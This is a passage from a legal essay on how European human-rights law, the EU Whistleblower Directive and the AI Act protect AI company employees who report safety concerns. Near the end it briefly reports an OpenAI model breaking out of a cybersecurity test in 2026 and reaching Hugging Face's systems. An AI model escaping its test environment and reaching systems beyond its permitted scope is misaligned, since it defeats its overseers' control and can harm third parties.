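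An AI company's lies to a regulator will usually fall into the first class, but many of the risks that worry AI staff will not. Without the other two classes, the Court could treat disclosures about those risks as plain breaches of confidence.

The category of reprehensible conduct is the more useful of the two. The Court drew it partly from *Heinisch*, where it had called information about shortcomings in the care of vulnerable people vitally important. A company that releases a model after ignoring alarming test results, or falsely tells the public that it has tested a model thoroughly, could plausibly be acting reprehensibly even if it breaks no law. The employee's case is stronger if the company has broken a public promise, because a judge can then measure its conduct against its own standard.

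The class of controversial matters might cover a company's confidential forecast that its products will eliminate many jobs, or a plan to let AI systems take over most of its safety research, because people disagree about whether such things are harmful. But the Court first described this class as information about "the functioning of public authorities". It added a few paragraphs later that information of public interest may "in certain cases" concern companies, particularly their commercial practices, the accountability of their directors and the wider economic good. It is therefore uncertain how far the class extends to a private AI laboratory. An employee's disclosure that a government agency is secretly using a model to select people for investigation fits the Court's wording much better.

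The Court also rejected the Luxembourg judges' demand for "essential, new and previously unknown" information. It said that public debates develop over time and that people may need to raise the alarm several times before anyone acts. The tax returns were valuable partly because ordinary taxpayers could understand them more easily than complex tax agreements. A company therefore cannot defeat an employee's claim to protection simply by pointing out that people have argued about AI risk for years. The harm also does not have to fall on the country where the employee works, because the Court accepts that information can be of public interest internationally.

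The public may be curious about many things that do not justify a breach of confidence, such as the private lives of executives. Judges must also consider why the information was secret. The public interest in publishing it must be much stronger if confidentiality protects patients' records that a company used for training than if it protects the company from embarrassment.

### The harm and the sanction

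Until 2023 the Court weighed the public interest mainly against damage to the employer. The Grand Chamber now requires national judges to consider all the harmful effects of a disclosure, including those on third parties and the public. In Halet's case these effects were the damage to PwC's reputation, the exposure of its clients, the theft of data and the breach of a statutory duty of professional secrecy.

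This change can work against employees. An AI engineer who publishes a model's weights, users' conversations or working instructions for defeating a safeguard may harm many people besides the employer. Judges will probably treat someone more favourably if they gave a journalist only what was needed to prove the point.

Employers have to show real harm. PwC had "a difficult year" but then grew, and the Luxembourg judges referred to damage to its image and a loss of confidence without saying how serious either was. The Court found that the public interest outweighed all the harm combined. In *Heinisch*, the Court accepted that accusations of fraud hurt a company's business, but thought that the nursing home's public owner had its own interest in an open investigation of poor care.

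The last criterion is the sanction. The Court worries that dismissal will frighten colleagues into silence. In *Halet*, it objected even to a fine of €1,000, because the conviction itself mattered more than the amount and Halet had already lost his job. The Court did not rule out criminal penalties for whistleblowers.

Applicants with an otherwise weak case seldom win because the sanction was harsh. Gawlik lost his job at once and was due to lose his residence permit with it, so his family had to leave Liechtenstein. The Court acknowledged this and still ruled against him. *Marchenko v. Ukraine* (2009) is an exception. A teacher and union representative had publicly accused a school director of misusing public funds, without sufficient proof. The Court accepted the part of his defamation conviction that concerned a public picket, but found a violation because his suspended one-year prison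 sentence was excessive.

### Can employees know in advance?

The five dissenters in *Halet* objected most strongly to the new class of controversial matters. Four of them wrote a joint opinion arguing that almost anything can spark a debate, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance, which doctors and bankers have good reason to keep secret. They said that illegality is fairly easy to recognise, that reprehensible but lawful acts are harder to identify, and that information the public will argue about is the hardest. They also thought the new class unnecessary because they considered that Halet had revealed reprehensible conduct. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected the new class.

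The four judges also thought the majority had treated Luxembourg unfairly, because the Court faulted Luxembourg's judges under criteria it had just changed, although they had carefully applied the existing ones. They were also surprised that the majority added several kinds of harm to the balance and still found for Halet. This last objection has some force, because the majority explained at length why the tax returns were valuable but said little about how much weight it gave to professional secrecy. The judgment therefore offers limited guidance for later cases.

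A more general criticism is that employees cannot know whether they are safe to speak, because courts apply the test case by case, years after the event. Media Defence, which supports journalists and intervened in the case, told the Court that any uncertainty would discourage whistleblowers. Judges have disagreed so often that an engineer deciding whether to call a journalist can hardly predict the result. Heinisch won in her first court, lost on appeal and won in Strasbourg. Gawlik lost, won and then lost again within Liechtenstein. Halet and the auditor leaked to the same journalist, but judges in Luxembourg protected only the auditor.

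The Court replied that it had applied the same criteria consistently since 2008, and that whether a disclosure serves the public interest depends on its circumstances and context. It declined Halet's invitation to write a general definition of a whistleblower. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which also intervened, wanted the Court to keep the criteria, which it said had provided legal certainty for years. It objected to the additional requirement that the disclosed information be new, and the Court then rejected that requirement.

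The Court's flexible test is particularly useful to AI staff because it can cover dangers that legislators have not foreseen. A fixed list of reportable breaches, like the one in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, can leave out such dangers, but it gives more certainty about the breaches it includes. Employees relying on the Court's test can reduce the uncertainty by reporting internally, checking their evidence and limiting what they disclose. They have far less control over how a judge will weigh the public interest against the harm.

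Commentators have mostly welcomed the Grand Chamber's approach. Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, called the judgment "highly protective of whistle-blowers". *The ECtHR Case Law on Whistleblowing*, a 2025 journal article, presents the Court's criteria as a benchmark for European and national legislators. The Court has since protected another private-sector employee who revealed inside information, in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), which concerned pollution at a chemical factory.

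### An evaluator who goes to a newspaper

Suppose an evaluator in the European office of an AI company tests whether a new model can help people carry out cyberattacks. The company has publicly promised not to release any model that exceeds a certain danger threshold. It releases this model even though the model exceeds the threshold, and no law forbids the release.

The evaluator confirms that the results apply to the version on sale, with all its safeguards. She complains to her manager and then to the company's safety committee, which tells her the decision is final. She gives a newspaper the test report, after removing all customer names and the prompts that produced the dangerous answers. The company dismisses her without notice, and the national courts uphold the dismissal.

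Her case on the choice of channel is fairly strong because she gave the company a chance to act and it refused. The company will argue that she should have gone to a regulator before a newspaper. That argument is serious if a regulator has the power to restrict the model or investigate the tests, but much weaker if it could only note that the release was legal.

Authenticity is her strongest point, because the report is genuine and she has checked that it describes the product people are using. The company may say the threshold was too cautious or the test exaggerates the danger. She does not need to prove that an attack will happen, as long as she reports the results accurately. If she told the newspaper the model was certain to cause a disaster, she would be claiming more than her evidence supports.

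Good faith should also be easy to show. Her internal complaints are evidence that she wanted the company to fix the problem, and she gains nothing from the article. Good faith would be harder to show if she had sold the report, or had timed its publication to help a competitor that was about to hire her.

The public interest is strong but open to dispute. She will argue that breaking a public safety promise is reprehensible and that the danger extends to anyone whose computers the model could help to attack. The company will reply that it lawfully changed a voluntary policy. If it announced the change before the release, that reply is fairly strong, and she may have to rely on the weaker argument that she contributed to a controversy about AI safety. If it kept quiet and let customers believe that the model had passed, a judge should readily find its conduct reprehensible.

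The company's best argument is the harm from the disclosure. The company may lose customers and investors, and criminals may learn from the article that the model is worth trying. The evaluator greatly reduced the second danger by removing the prompts. Losing business because of accurate safety information is also a less persuasive harm than the exposure of a trade secret, though her contract and confidentiality law may give the company further arguments. The sanction favours her, because the company imposed the heaviest one available without trying a milder one.

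Together, these points mean she should win in Strasbourg, especially if the national judges relied on her duty of confidentiality without examining the public interest. A careful national judgment that set out specific harm to customers would be harder to overturn.

Now suppose she went to the newspaper without complaining internally. She would cite *Halet* and say that releasing models is the company's normal, lawful business. The company could answer that PwC's managers had no reason to stop the work that Halet exposed, whereas its own safety committee existed to enforce the threshold she was worried about. The company's argument is better, and she would probably lose if the committee was independent and had not seen the results. But if the chief executive had read the report and approved the release anyway, or the company had dismissed the last person who objected, an internal complaint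 would have been as pointless as it was for Guja, and she would still have a good chance of winning.

Suppose instead that she complained internally but never checked the data. She relied on a summary that she knew left out the final safeguards, although the full results were on a server she could open. The released model turns out to have passed. She would be in much the same position as Gawlik, and would probably lose despite her honesty and the harsh dismissal. If the company had denied her access to the full results and ignored her requests for them, she could argue that she had done all the checking she could. If the summary happened to be right, her carelessness would probably matter much less, because the public would have received accurate information about a real danger.

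## How the EU Whistleblower Directive protects a report

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learned of a breach of EU law through work, reasonably believe the information is true and send it to a permitted recipient. These conditions replace most of the Strasbourg court's weighing of interests, and people can largely check them before they act. But the directive covers only breaches in listed areas, and the 27 member states have written the conditions into national law with varying accuracy.

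### Who qualifies

Article 4 covers people in the private or public sector who acquired the information they report in a "work-related context". They include employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. The article therefore covers a freelancer whom an AI company hires to attack an unreleased model and a subcontractor's employee who labels training data, but not a customer who finds a problem with the model at home.

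Protection continues after the job ends, so an engineer can leave a company first and report it later. It also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment.

The ban on retaliation also covers some people who have not reported anything. It protects "facilitators" (individuals who help with a report in a work-related context), as well as colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. It also protects companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, which matters to a consultant whose small firm depends on one large client. Organisations that advise whistleblowers are not guaranteed this protection. Nowers and Terracol (2026) criticise this gap in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* because charities often provide support that states do not.

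### What the person must know and believe

The report must concern a breach of EU law. Article 2 lists ten areas:

- public procurement
- financial services, money laundering and terrorist financing
- product safety
- transport safety
- protection of the environment
- radiation and nuclear safety
- food safety and animal welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
- privacy, personal data and the security of networks and information systems

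An annex lists the EU acts covered in each area. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's finances or its internal market, including breaches of competition and state aid rules, and some corporate tax arrangements. The AI Act has a provision linking it to the Directive.

Under Article 5, a breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. The second category includes some conduct that complies with the letter of the law, such as an artificial arrangement to avoid tax. Dangerous conduct falls into this category only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule.

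A whistleblower can report a breach before it happens. Article 5 covers reasonable suspicions, attempts at concealment, and potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". If an engineer sees that her company is about to sell a product that fails an EU safety requirement, she can report it before the launch. A feeling that something may eventually go wrong with the product is not enough.

Article 6 requires that the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. A whistleblower who makes a reasonable mistake about either is still protected. Protecting mistakes about scope matters because few engineers can say which EU act covers a problem they have found. Anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties under Article 23.

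Under Article 6, a whistleblower's motive does not affect whether they are protected. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), its review of the national laws, confirms this reading. Under the Directive, a grudge like the one that counted against the housing official in *Langner* would be relevant only as evidence that the whistleblower did not believe the accusation.

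The standard for checking facts may also be a little easier to meet than in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein*, where a doctor wrongly suspected euthanasia. The Directive requires reasonable grounds, while the Strasbourg court required careful verification. But a judge could well decide that a senior doctor who had not read the decisive files lacked reasonable grounds, so it would be risky for employees to rely on the difference.

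The Directive does not cover all information. Article 3 leaves in place national and EU rules on classified information, criminal procedure, legal and medical privilege, and the secrecy of judges' deliberations. It also leaves national security to the member states. An engineer who builds a targeting system for an army may therefore have far less protection than a colleague who works on a shopping assistant.

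### Reporting to the company or an authority

Article 8 requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel. The channel must be open to the company's own workers but not necessarily to freelancers or former staff. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share staff and other resources for receiving and investigating reports. Those with fewer than 50 are exempt unless they operate in certain regulated sectors, such as finance, but a member state may extend the duty to them after assessing the risks of their work. An AI start-up with 30 employees may therefore have no channel.

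The company must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up. It must acknowledge the report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why, even if its investigation is unfinished.

Article 10 lets employees report to an authority their state has designated without using this channel first, and Article 6 gives the same protection to people who report to the relevant EU bodies. States must encourage internal reporting where it would work and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but they may not require it. This is better for employees than the Strasbourg test, which requires an employee who bypasses her managers to explain why.

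The authority must also acknowledge the report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks it not to or doing so could reveal who she is. It then has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If the matter is outside its powers, it must pass the report securely to the right authority and tell the whistleblower. States may let authorities close clearly minor cases, but the whistleblower remains protected.

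Companies and authorities may reveal the whistleblower's identity only to the staff who handle reports, unless she explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. They must normally warn her before a legally required disclosure. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities have to accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as other whistleblowers.

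### Going public

Article 15 protects disclosure to the public, including through the press, in three situations:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limits.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
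- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

In the first situation, the choice of channel determines how long the employee must wait before going public. Suppose an engineer reports internally on 1 March and the company acknowledges the report on 8 March. The company has until 8 June to respond. If it does nothing and she then goes to an authority, the authority has until about September to respond, or December in a justified case. If she had gone to the authority on 1 March, she could have gone public in June or, at the latest, around September. Even a three-month wait would end well after a product release planned for the following week.

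Article 15's exception for imminent danger applies only when the danger comes from a breach. The exception was written for emergencies, and its phrase "irreversible damage" describes many people's fears about AI, but a researcher who is certain that a lawful release will kill people cannot use Article 15, however strong her evidence.

Fear of the employer alone does not satisfy the third condition, because the risk of retaliation must arise from reporting to an authority. An employee who is afraid of her manager should therefore usually contact a regulator before a journalist. An ignored internal complaint is not enough either. An evaluator who complains to her company's safety committee and then goes to a newspaper has a good case at the European Court of Human Rights, but under the Directive she would need to show an emergency or a good reason for bypassing the authorities.

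Where national law protects people who speak directly to the press as part of freedom of expression, an employee can rely on that law without meeting the conditions in Article 15.

### What counts as retaliation

The Directive defines retaliation as any act or omission at work that a report or disclosure prompts and that causes, or may cause, unjustified harm. Article 19 bans threats and attempts as well. It gives the following examples:

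- suspending, laying off or dismissing the worker, ending a temporary contract early, or refusing to renew it or make it permanent when the worker could legitimately expect a permanent job
- demotion, a withheld promotion, lower pay, and changes to the worker's duties, hours or place of work
- withholding training, or giving a bad performance review or reference
- reprimands, fines and other disciplinary measures
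- coercion, intimidation, harassment, ostracism, discrimination and other unfair treatment
- referring the worker for psychiatric or medical examination
- damage to reputation, especially on social media, and loss of income or business
- blacklisting the worker under a formal or informal agreement across an industry
- cancelling a contract for goods or services, a licence or a permit

The list is not exhaustive. It does not mention shares or stock options, but it does include financial loss, which a company causes when it cancels an employee's equity because of a report. Moving a safety researcher to a team where she can no longer see test results would be a change of duties. Blacklisting could be especially damaging in AI, where only a few companies build the most advanced models. However, blacklisting as the list describes it requires some agreement within the industry, which an applicant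 will struggle to show from several rejections alone.

Article 23 requires states to penalise people and companies that retaliate, obstruct reports, reveal a whistleblower's identity or bring vexatious lawsuits. The Directive also shields whistleblowers from liability for breaching secrecy, prevents contracts from waiving its protection, and makes it easier to prove retaliation.

### Fixed conditions or a balance of interests

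Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans, in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, describe two European systems of protection, one based on statutory criteria under the Directive and the other on a proportionality test under the Convention. They point out that the Directive leaves out the Strasbourg court's assessment of harm to the employer. If a company loses its largest customer because of an accurate report to a regulator, the whistleblower is still protected. She also does not have to show that the public interest was especially strong or the punishment especially harsh, since even a formal reprimand is unlawful if the report prompted it.

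For someone whose concern clearly falls within the listed areas, relying on the Directive is much safer than relying on the six criteria. Judges must still interpret some of its conditions, notably "reasonable grounds", "appropriate action" and "manifest danger", but most of this uncertainty concerns public disclosure. An employee who reports an evident breach of product safety law to the right authority has little reason to worry about how a court will balance the interests.

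The drawback is the Directive's limited scope, as a recent Hungarian case illustrates. Just Access' *The EU Whistleblower Directive* (2026) recounts the case of Bence Szabó, a police cybercrime investigator. In July 2025, he came to suspect that an intelligence agency was using an investigation into child abuse material as cover to infiltrate the computer system of Tisza, then the main opposition party. His superiors dismissed or ignored his warnings. In March 2026, he described the operation in a video interview. He lost his job and came under criminal investigation for abuse of office.

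Just Access, a human rights organisation, concludes that the Directive did not protect Szabó because he exposed an abuse of state power rather than a breach of EU law. That conclusion could be disputed, since the Directive covers network security and personal data, but it also leaves national security to the states. Just Access adds that Hungary's implementing law does not protect any disclosure through the media, contrary to Article 15. Szabó would have a much better argument under the Convention, because Iacob Guja won his case under it after he also exposed political interference in a criminal investigation.

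AI staff face the same problem when their company breaks its own safety policy. The Directive's fixed conditions help an employee only if she can identify an EU rule that the company also broke, perhaps one against misleading consumers.

The limits also reduce the certainty that the conditions provide. The European Economic and Social Committee advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* warns that restricting protection to particular areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage people from reporting. The rule on reasonable mistakes partly solves this problem, but an employee can only guess which mistakes a judge will consider reasonable.

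The Directive allows member states to extend protection to areas it does not cover, and the European Commission found that a large majority had done so. Roughly half added specific areas of national law, such as corruption or serious crimes, and several included all breaches, or all serious breaches, of national law that may harm the public interest. These extensions mostly concern illegal acts, so they do little to protect employees who report a danger that no law addresses.

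### How the states have carried it out

States had until 17 December 2021 to pass the necessary laws, and only three met the deadline. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 in January 2022 and took six of them to the EU's Court of Justice in March 2023. The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024. *Failure to fulfil obligations* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) lists what the Court ordered five more states to pay on 6 March 2025: €34 million for Germany, €2.3 million for the Czech Republic, €1.75 million for Hungary, €500,000 for Estonia and €375,000 for Luxembourg. Estonia also faced €1,500 for every further day of delay.

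Germany blamed its delay in passing the law on its 2021 elections and the need for a parliamentary conciliation committee, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*. The Court replied that a state's internal circumstances do not excuse such a delay.

All 27 states now have one. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026), none of these laws fully complied with the Directive as of April 2026, and the Commission had not yet taken enforcement action over their content. The network campaigns for whistleblowers, but the Commission's own review in 2024 also found faults throughout the national laws. Several of them weaken the Directive's main advantages over the Strasbourg test:

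- Several states require employees to report internally first, or allow direct reports to an authority only in certain circumstances.
- A few appear to take the whistleblower's motives into account.
- Several left out reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, or attempts at concealment.
- Several omitted the examples of when a person may go straight to the public, and a few misdefined danger to the public interest or the risk of retaliation.
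- About half had problems with the rules on national security and classified information, and some of them exclude such information completely.

The missing words about likely breaches matter most for AI, since many warnings are meant to stop a release before it does harm. National judges must interpret their own law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an employee in a dispute with a private company generally cannot use the Directive to override national law. She should therefore check the national law before reporting.

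The Commission examined only the wording of the laws because it had too little information on how they worked in practice. Nowers and Terracol report some progress in practice, with internal channels now much more common, more reports in some countries and significant penalties for a few employers that retaliated. Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* draws on three studies from early 2026 and concludes that the Directive has raised minimum standards across the EU without making protection uniform.

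### Unanswered questions and the 2026 evaluation

The Court of Justice has given national judges little guidance on the conditions for protection. Abazi and colleagues describe three cases in which national courts asked it to interpret the Directive. In *Himov*, the national court asked, among other things, what "no appropriate action" and "reasonable grounds" mean and whether a person must report both internally and externally before going public. These questions matter most to an employee considering going to the press, but the Court found them manifestly inadmissible because the national court had supplied too little information. *Čurilla* concerned the role of whistleblowing authorities in court proceedings. The Court closed it without a ruling in November 2025, after the authority involved withdrew its application to take part.

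The third case came from Belgium's Constitutional Court in November 2024 and was still pending when Abazi and colleagues wrote. The Belgian judges asked whether the exception for lawyers' privileged information must, or may, also cover other legal professionals with a duty of confidentiality, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Grondwettelijk Hof (Belgium)* (2025). A broad exception could leave much of what a company's in-house lawyers know outside the Directive's protection. At an AI company, these lawyers may be the first to learn that a planned release would break the law.

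The Commission also had to evaluate the Directive by 17 December 2025 and consider whether to extend it to further areas of law, but it missed that date. It called for evidence in August 2025 and ran a public questionnaire from January to April 2026. Nowers and Terracol report that more than half of the 74 responses to the call for evidence came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences. The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when experts from the member states met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of a supporting study. Slovenia's anti-corruption commission reported on the meeting in *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*.

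Campaigners fear that the evaluation will lead to weaker rules. Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask the EU, as part of its drive to reduce paperwork, to make internal channels compulsory only for employers with at least 250 workers, instead of 50. The EESC agrees that small companies often lack the money and expertise to run a channel, but recommends shared channels. A higher threshold would free many smaller AI companies from the duty, although their staff could still report to an authority.

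Nowers and Terracol would prefer to leave the Directive's text unchanged and make states apply it properly. This makes sense for employees whose concerns the Directive already covers, since most of their difficulties come from faulty national laws and weak enforcement. It offers less to AI staff worried about risks that don't involve breaking the law, because the text itself doesn't cover those concerns.

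## Which AI concerns EU law covers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act in the same way as people who report unsafe products or money laundering. This protection covers many concerns about AI, but it leaves out others because the AI Act exempts some kinds of work, postpones some duties and does not forbid companies from developing AI quickly.

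### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It adds no conditions, so the Directive's usual conditions apply.

Article 87 took effect later than some of the duties it helps to enforce. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the AI Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, since 2 August 2025. Article 87 followed on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Until then, employees who reported breaches had no protection under the Act itself. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people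 whose employers retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by making a report.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, argues in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the AI Act, because the Act is a product safety law and the Directive covered product safety. But an annex to the Directive lists the product safety laws it covers, and legislators would hardly have needed Article 87 if the AI Act had been among them. The dispute now matters mainly to people who lost their jobs over an earlier report.

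Some of those people can rely on other EU laws. Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the Directive could already protect reports involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. For example, a data scientist could report that her company had trained a model on patients' records without a lawful basis. A salesperson could report that the company was advertising safety tests it had never run. These laws also apply in several areas that the AI Act leaves out.

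Article 87 also has a technical weakness, because the Directive works through national statutes and some of them list the EU laws they cover. In a guide for a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Koivula and Koch warned that some states might be slow to add the AI Act. An employee in such a state can argue that Article 87 binds her employer anyway because it is part of a regulation. The employer can answer that the article only refers to a directive, which cannot impose duties on a private company. The employee's argument seems better, since legislators chose to put the rule in a regulation and gave it a starting date. She would still be safer if her national law named the AI Act or covered breaches of law in general.

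### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides such a model or an AI system the Office supervises, including current and former employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also remain anonymous, even when the Office asks them questions through a secure inbox.

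Pingen reports that the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to explain what it has done, or six in exceptional cases. The fourteen-day answer helps employees because they may find it hard to tell which authority supervises their product.

The Office supervises all general-purpose models but shares responsibility with national authorities for AI systems, the products that companies build with those models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published in July, changed how they divide this responsibility when it amended the AI Act. The Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines.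 National authorities supervise most other systems and some that would otherwise go to the Office, including those for critical infrastructure and regulated products such as medical devices.

An engineer at Google can therefore report Google's own chatbot to the AI Office, but an engineer at a start-up that built a recruitment tool on Google's model should go to a national authority. AIWI says the Office will refer her to the right channel if she contacts it by mistake.

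The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool can handle reports about banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to the Latvian central bank's guide, *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The Office also runs two complaint channels, one for the public and one for companies that build on other companies' models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that both require complainants to give their names. An employee who uses a complaint form instead of the whistleblower tool could therefore lose her anonymity.

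The Office's confidentiality policy appears strong as written. AIWI, which advised on the drafting, says three designated staff members receive all reports and the Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with others. AIWI also says it cannot verify how well this works in practice. No policy can prevent a company from guessing who made a report. If only six people saw an alarming test result, the company may suspect all six as soon as the Office asks about it.

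The tool also accepts some reports that the Directive does not cover. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about other activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A researcher can therefore warn the Office about a lawful but dangerous model. If her employer finds out and dismisses her, the Directive protects her only if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach. Otherwise she must rely on national law or on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

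The Directive gives people who report to the relevant EU bodies the same protection as people who report to a national authority, so an employee should lose little by going straight to the AI Office. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool opened, expected reporting to a national authority to give employees the strongest protection. If her employer retaliates, an employee who reports to the AI Office still has to bring her claim in a national court. People who work outside the EU can use the tool too, but EU law will not normally protect them from retaliation.

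Since August 2026, the Office has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the Office prefers to discuss compliance with the company first. If that fails, it can demand information or access to a model, require the company to reduce risks, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or recall the model. These powers weaken an employee's case for going straight to a newspaper.

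There is some evidence that insiders wanted a channel like this. AIWI surveyed insiders at leading AI companies in 2025 and quoted two of them in its announcement. One wanted to be certain that using the channel was authorised, and the other thought it would make whistleblowing routine. The announcement does not give the number of people who took part or how many agreed, so it cannot show how common these views are.

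AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. This count would not include confidential reports to regulators, so it does not show that insiders prefer journalists to regulators.

### Which concerns allege a breach

The table lists common concerns and shows whether the AI Act, as it stood in early December 2026, brings reports about them under the Directive's protection. Where the answer is no, the same facts may still breach another EU law.

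| Concern | Provision of the AI Act | Does the Directive protect a report? |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells or uses AI for a banned purpose, such as harmful manipulation or unfair scoring of people | Article 5 | Yes. New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, began on 2 December 2026. |
| The provider of a model with systemic risk skips evaluations, fails to reduce serious risks, conceals a serious incident or secures the model poorly | Article 55 | Yes, if the model is on the EU market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. |
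| The provider of a general-purpose model lacks technical documentation, a copyright policy or a summary of its training data | Article 53 | Yes, with the same extra time for older models. |
| A chatbot does not tell users that they are dealing with AI | Article 50 | Yes. |
| A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, lacks proper risk management or human oversight | Articles 8 to 27, with dates in Article 113 | Doubtful, because these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028. |
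| A company uses a dangerous model only internally | Article 55 and recital 97 | Doubtful, because the rules for models may not cover purely internal use. |
| Researchers carry out dangerous work before any release | Article 2(8) | Usually no, unless a release in breach of the Act is very likely. |
| A company breaks its own safety policy | Article 55 | Only if the employee reasonably believes that the company has also broken a legal duty. |
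| A company supplies AI solely for military or national security use | Article 2(3) | No. |
| AI development is moving too fast | None | No. |

Systemic risk, in the second row, is the risk that the most capable general-purpose models will cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Article 55 is the most useful provision for many safety researchers because they can report a missing evaluation without having to prove that the model would have caused a disaster.

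### Duties that do not apply yet

The AI Act's most detailed rules concern high-risk systems. Providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Under the amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices.

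Article 87 is already in force, but a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. An employee who complains in December 2026 that a recruitment system lacks human oversight must therefore argue that a breach is "very likely to occur", the Directive's standard for future breaches. That argument is weak while the company still has a year to fix the system. It would be much stronger in November 2027 if she could show that management had decided to launch a new system in January without the required safeguards.

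The employee must also check when the system first went on sale. The rules will apply to a system that went on sale before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never owe these duties to its private customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

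If an employee reports too early because she did not know about the postponement, the Directive's rule on reasonable mistakes may still protect her. Few engineers follow amendments to EU regulations, though a judge would probably expect a compliance officer to know more. It is safer to base the report on a law that already applies. For example, a system that automatically rejects job applicants may breach data protection law.

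### Models that stay inside the company

A company may use a powerful model internally, for instance to write code, long before releasing the model. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive will protect reports about risks that arise only from internal use.

The company's best argument comes from recital 97, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The employee can answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. She can add that a model that writes much of a commercial product's code may be essential to that product. Her position is stronger if the internal model is a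 version of one already on the EU market.

The uncertainty about whether Article 55 covers internal use partly helps the employee, because the Directive protects reasonable mistakes about its scope. If specialists cannot say whether the article applies, a judge can hardly call her belief that it does unreasonable. Some internal uses clearly breach the Act. For example, a company that uses AI to infer its employees' emotions at work violates Article 5 unless it has a medical or safety reason, even if it never sells the system.

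Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A researcher who thinks an experiment could produce a dangerous model therefore usually cannot point to a breach of the Act.

This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and researchers must still obey other EU laws. Article 52 also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, so this duty may arise before release. Once a company plans a release, an employee can report that the company is very likely to breach Article 55 by skipping the required evaluations. The exclusion therefore matters most for dangerous research that the company does not intend to release.

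The OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems is a difficult case under these rules. An employee in Europe who had foreseen the incident could have cited Article 55 if the model was a version of one on the EU market. If the model was purely experimental, OpenAI could have invoked the exclusion for research and testing.

### Broken safety policies and the Code of Practice

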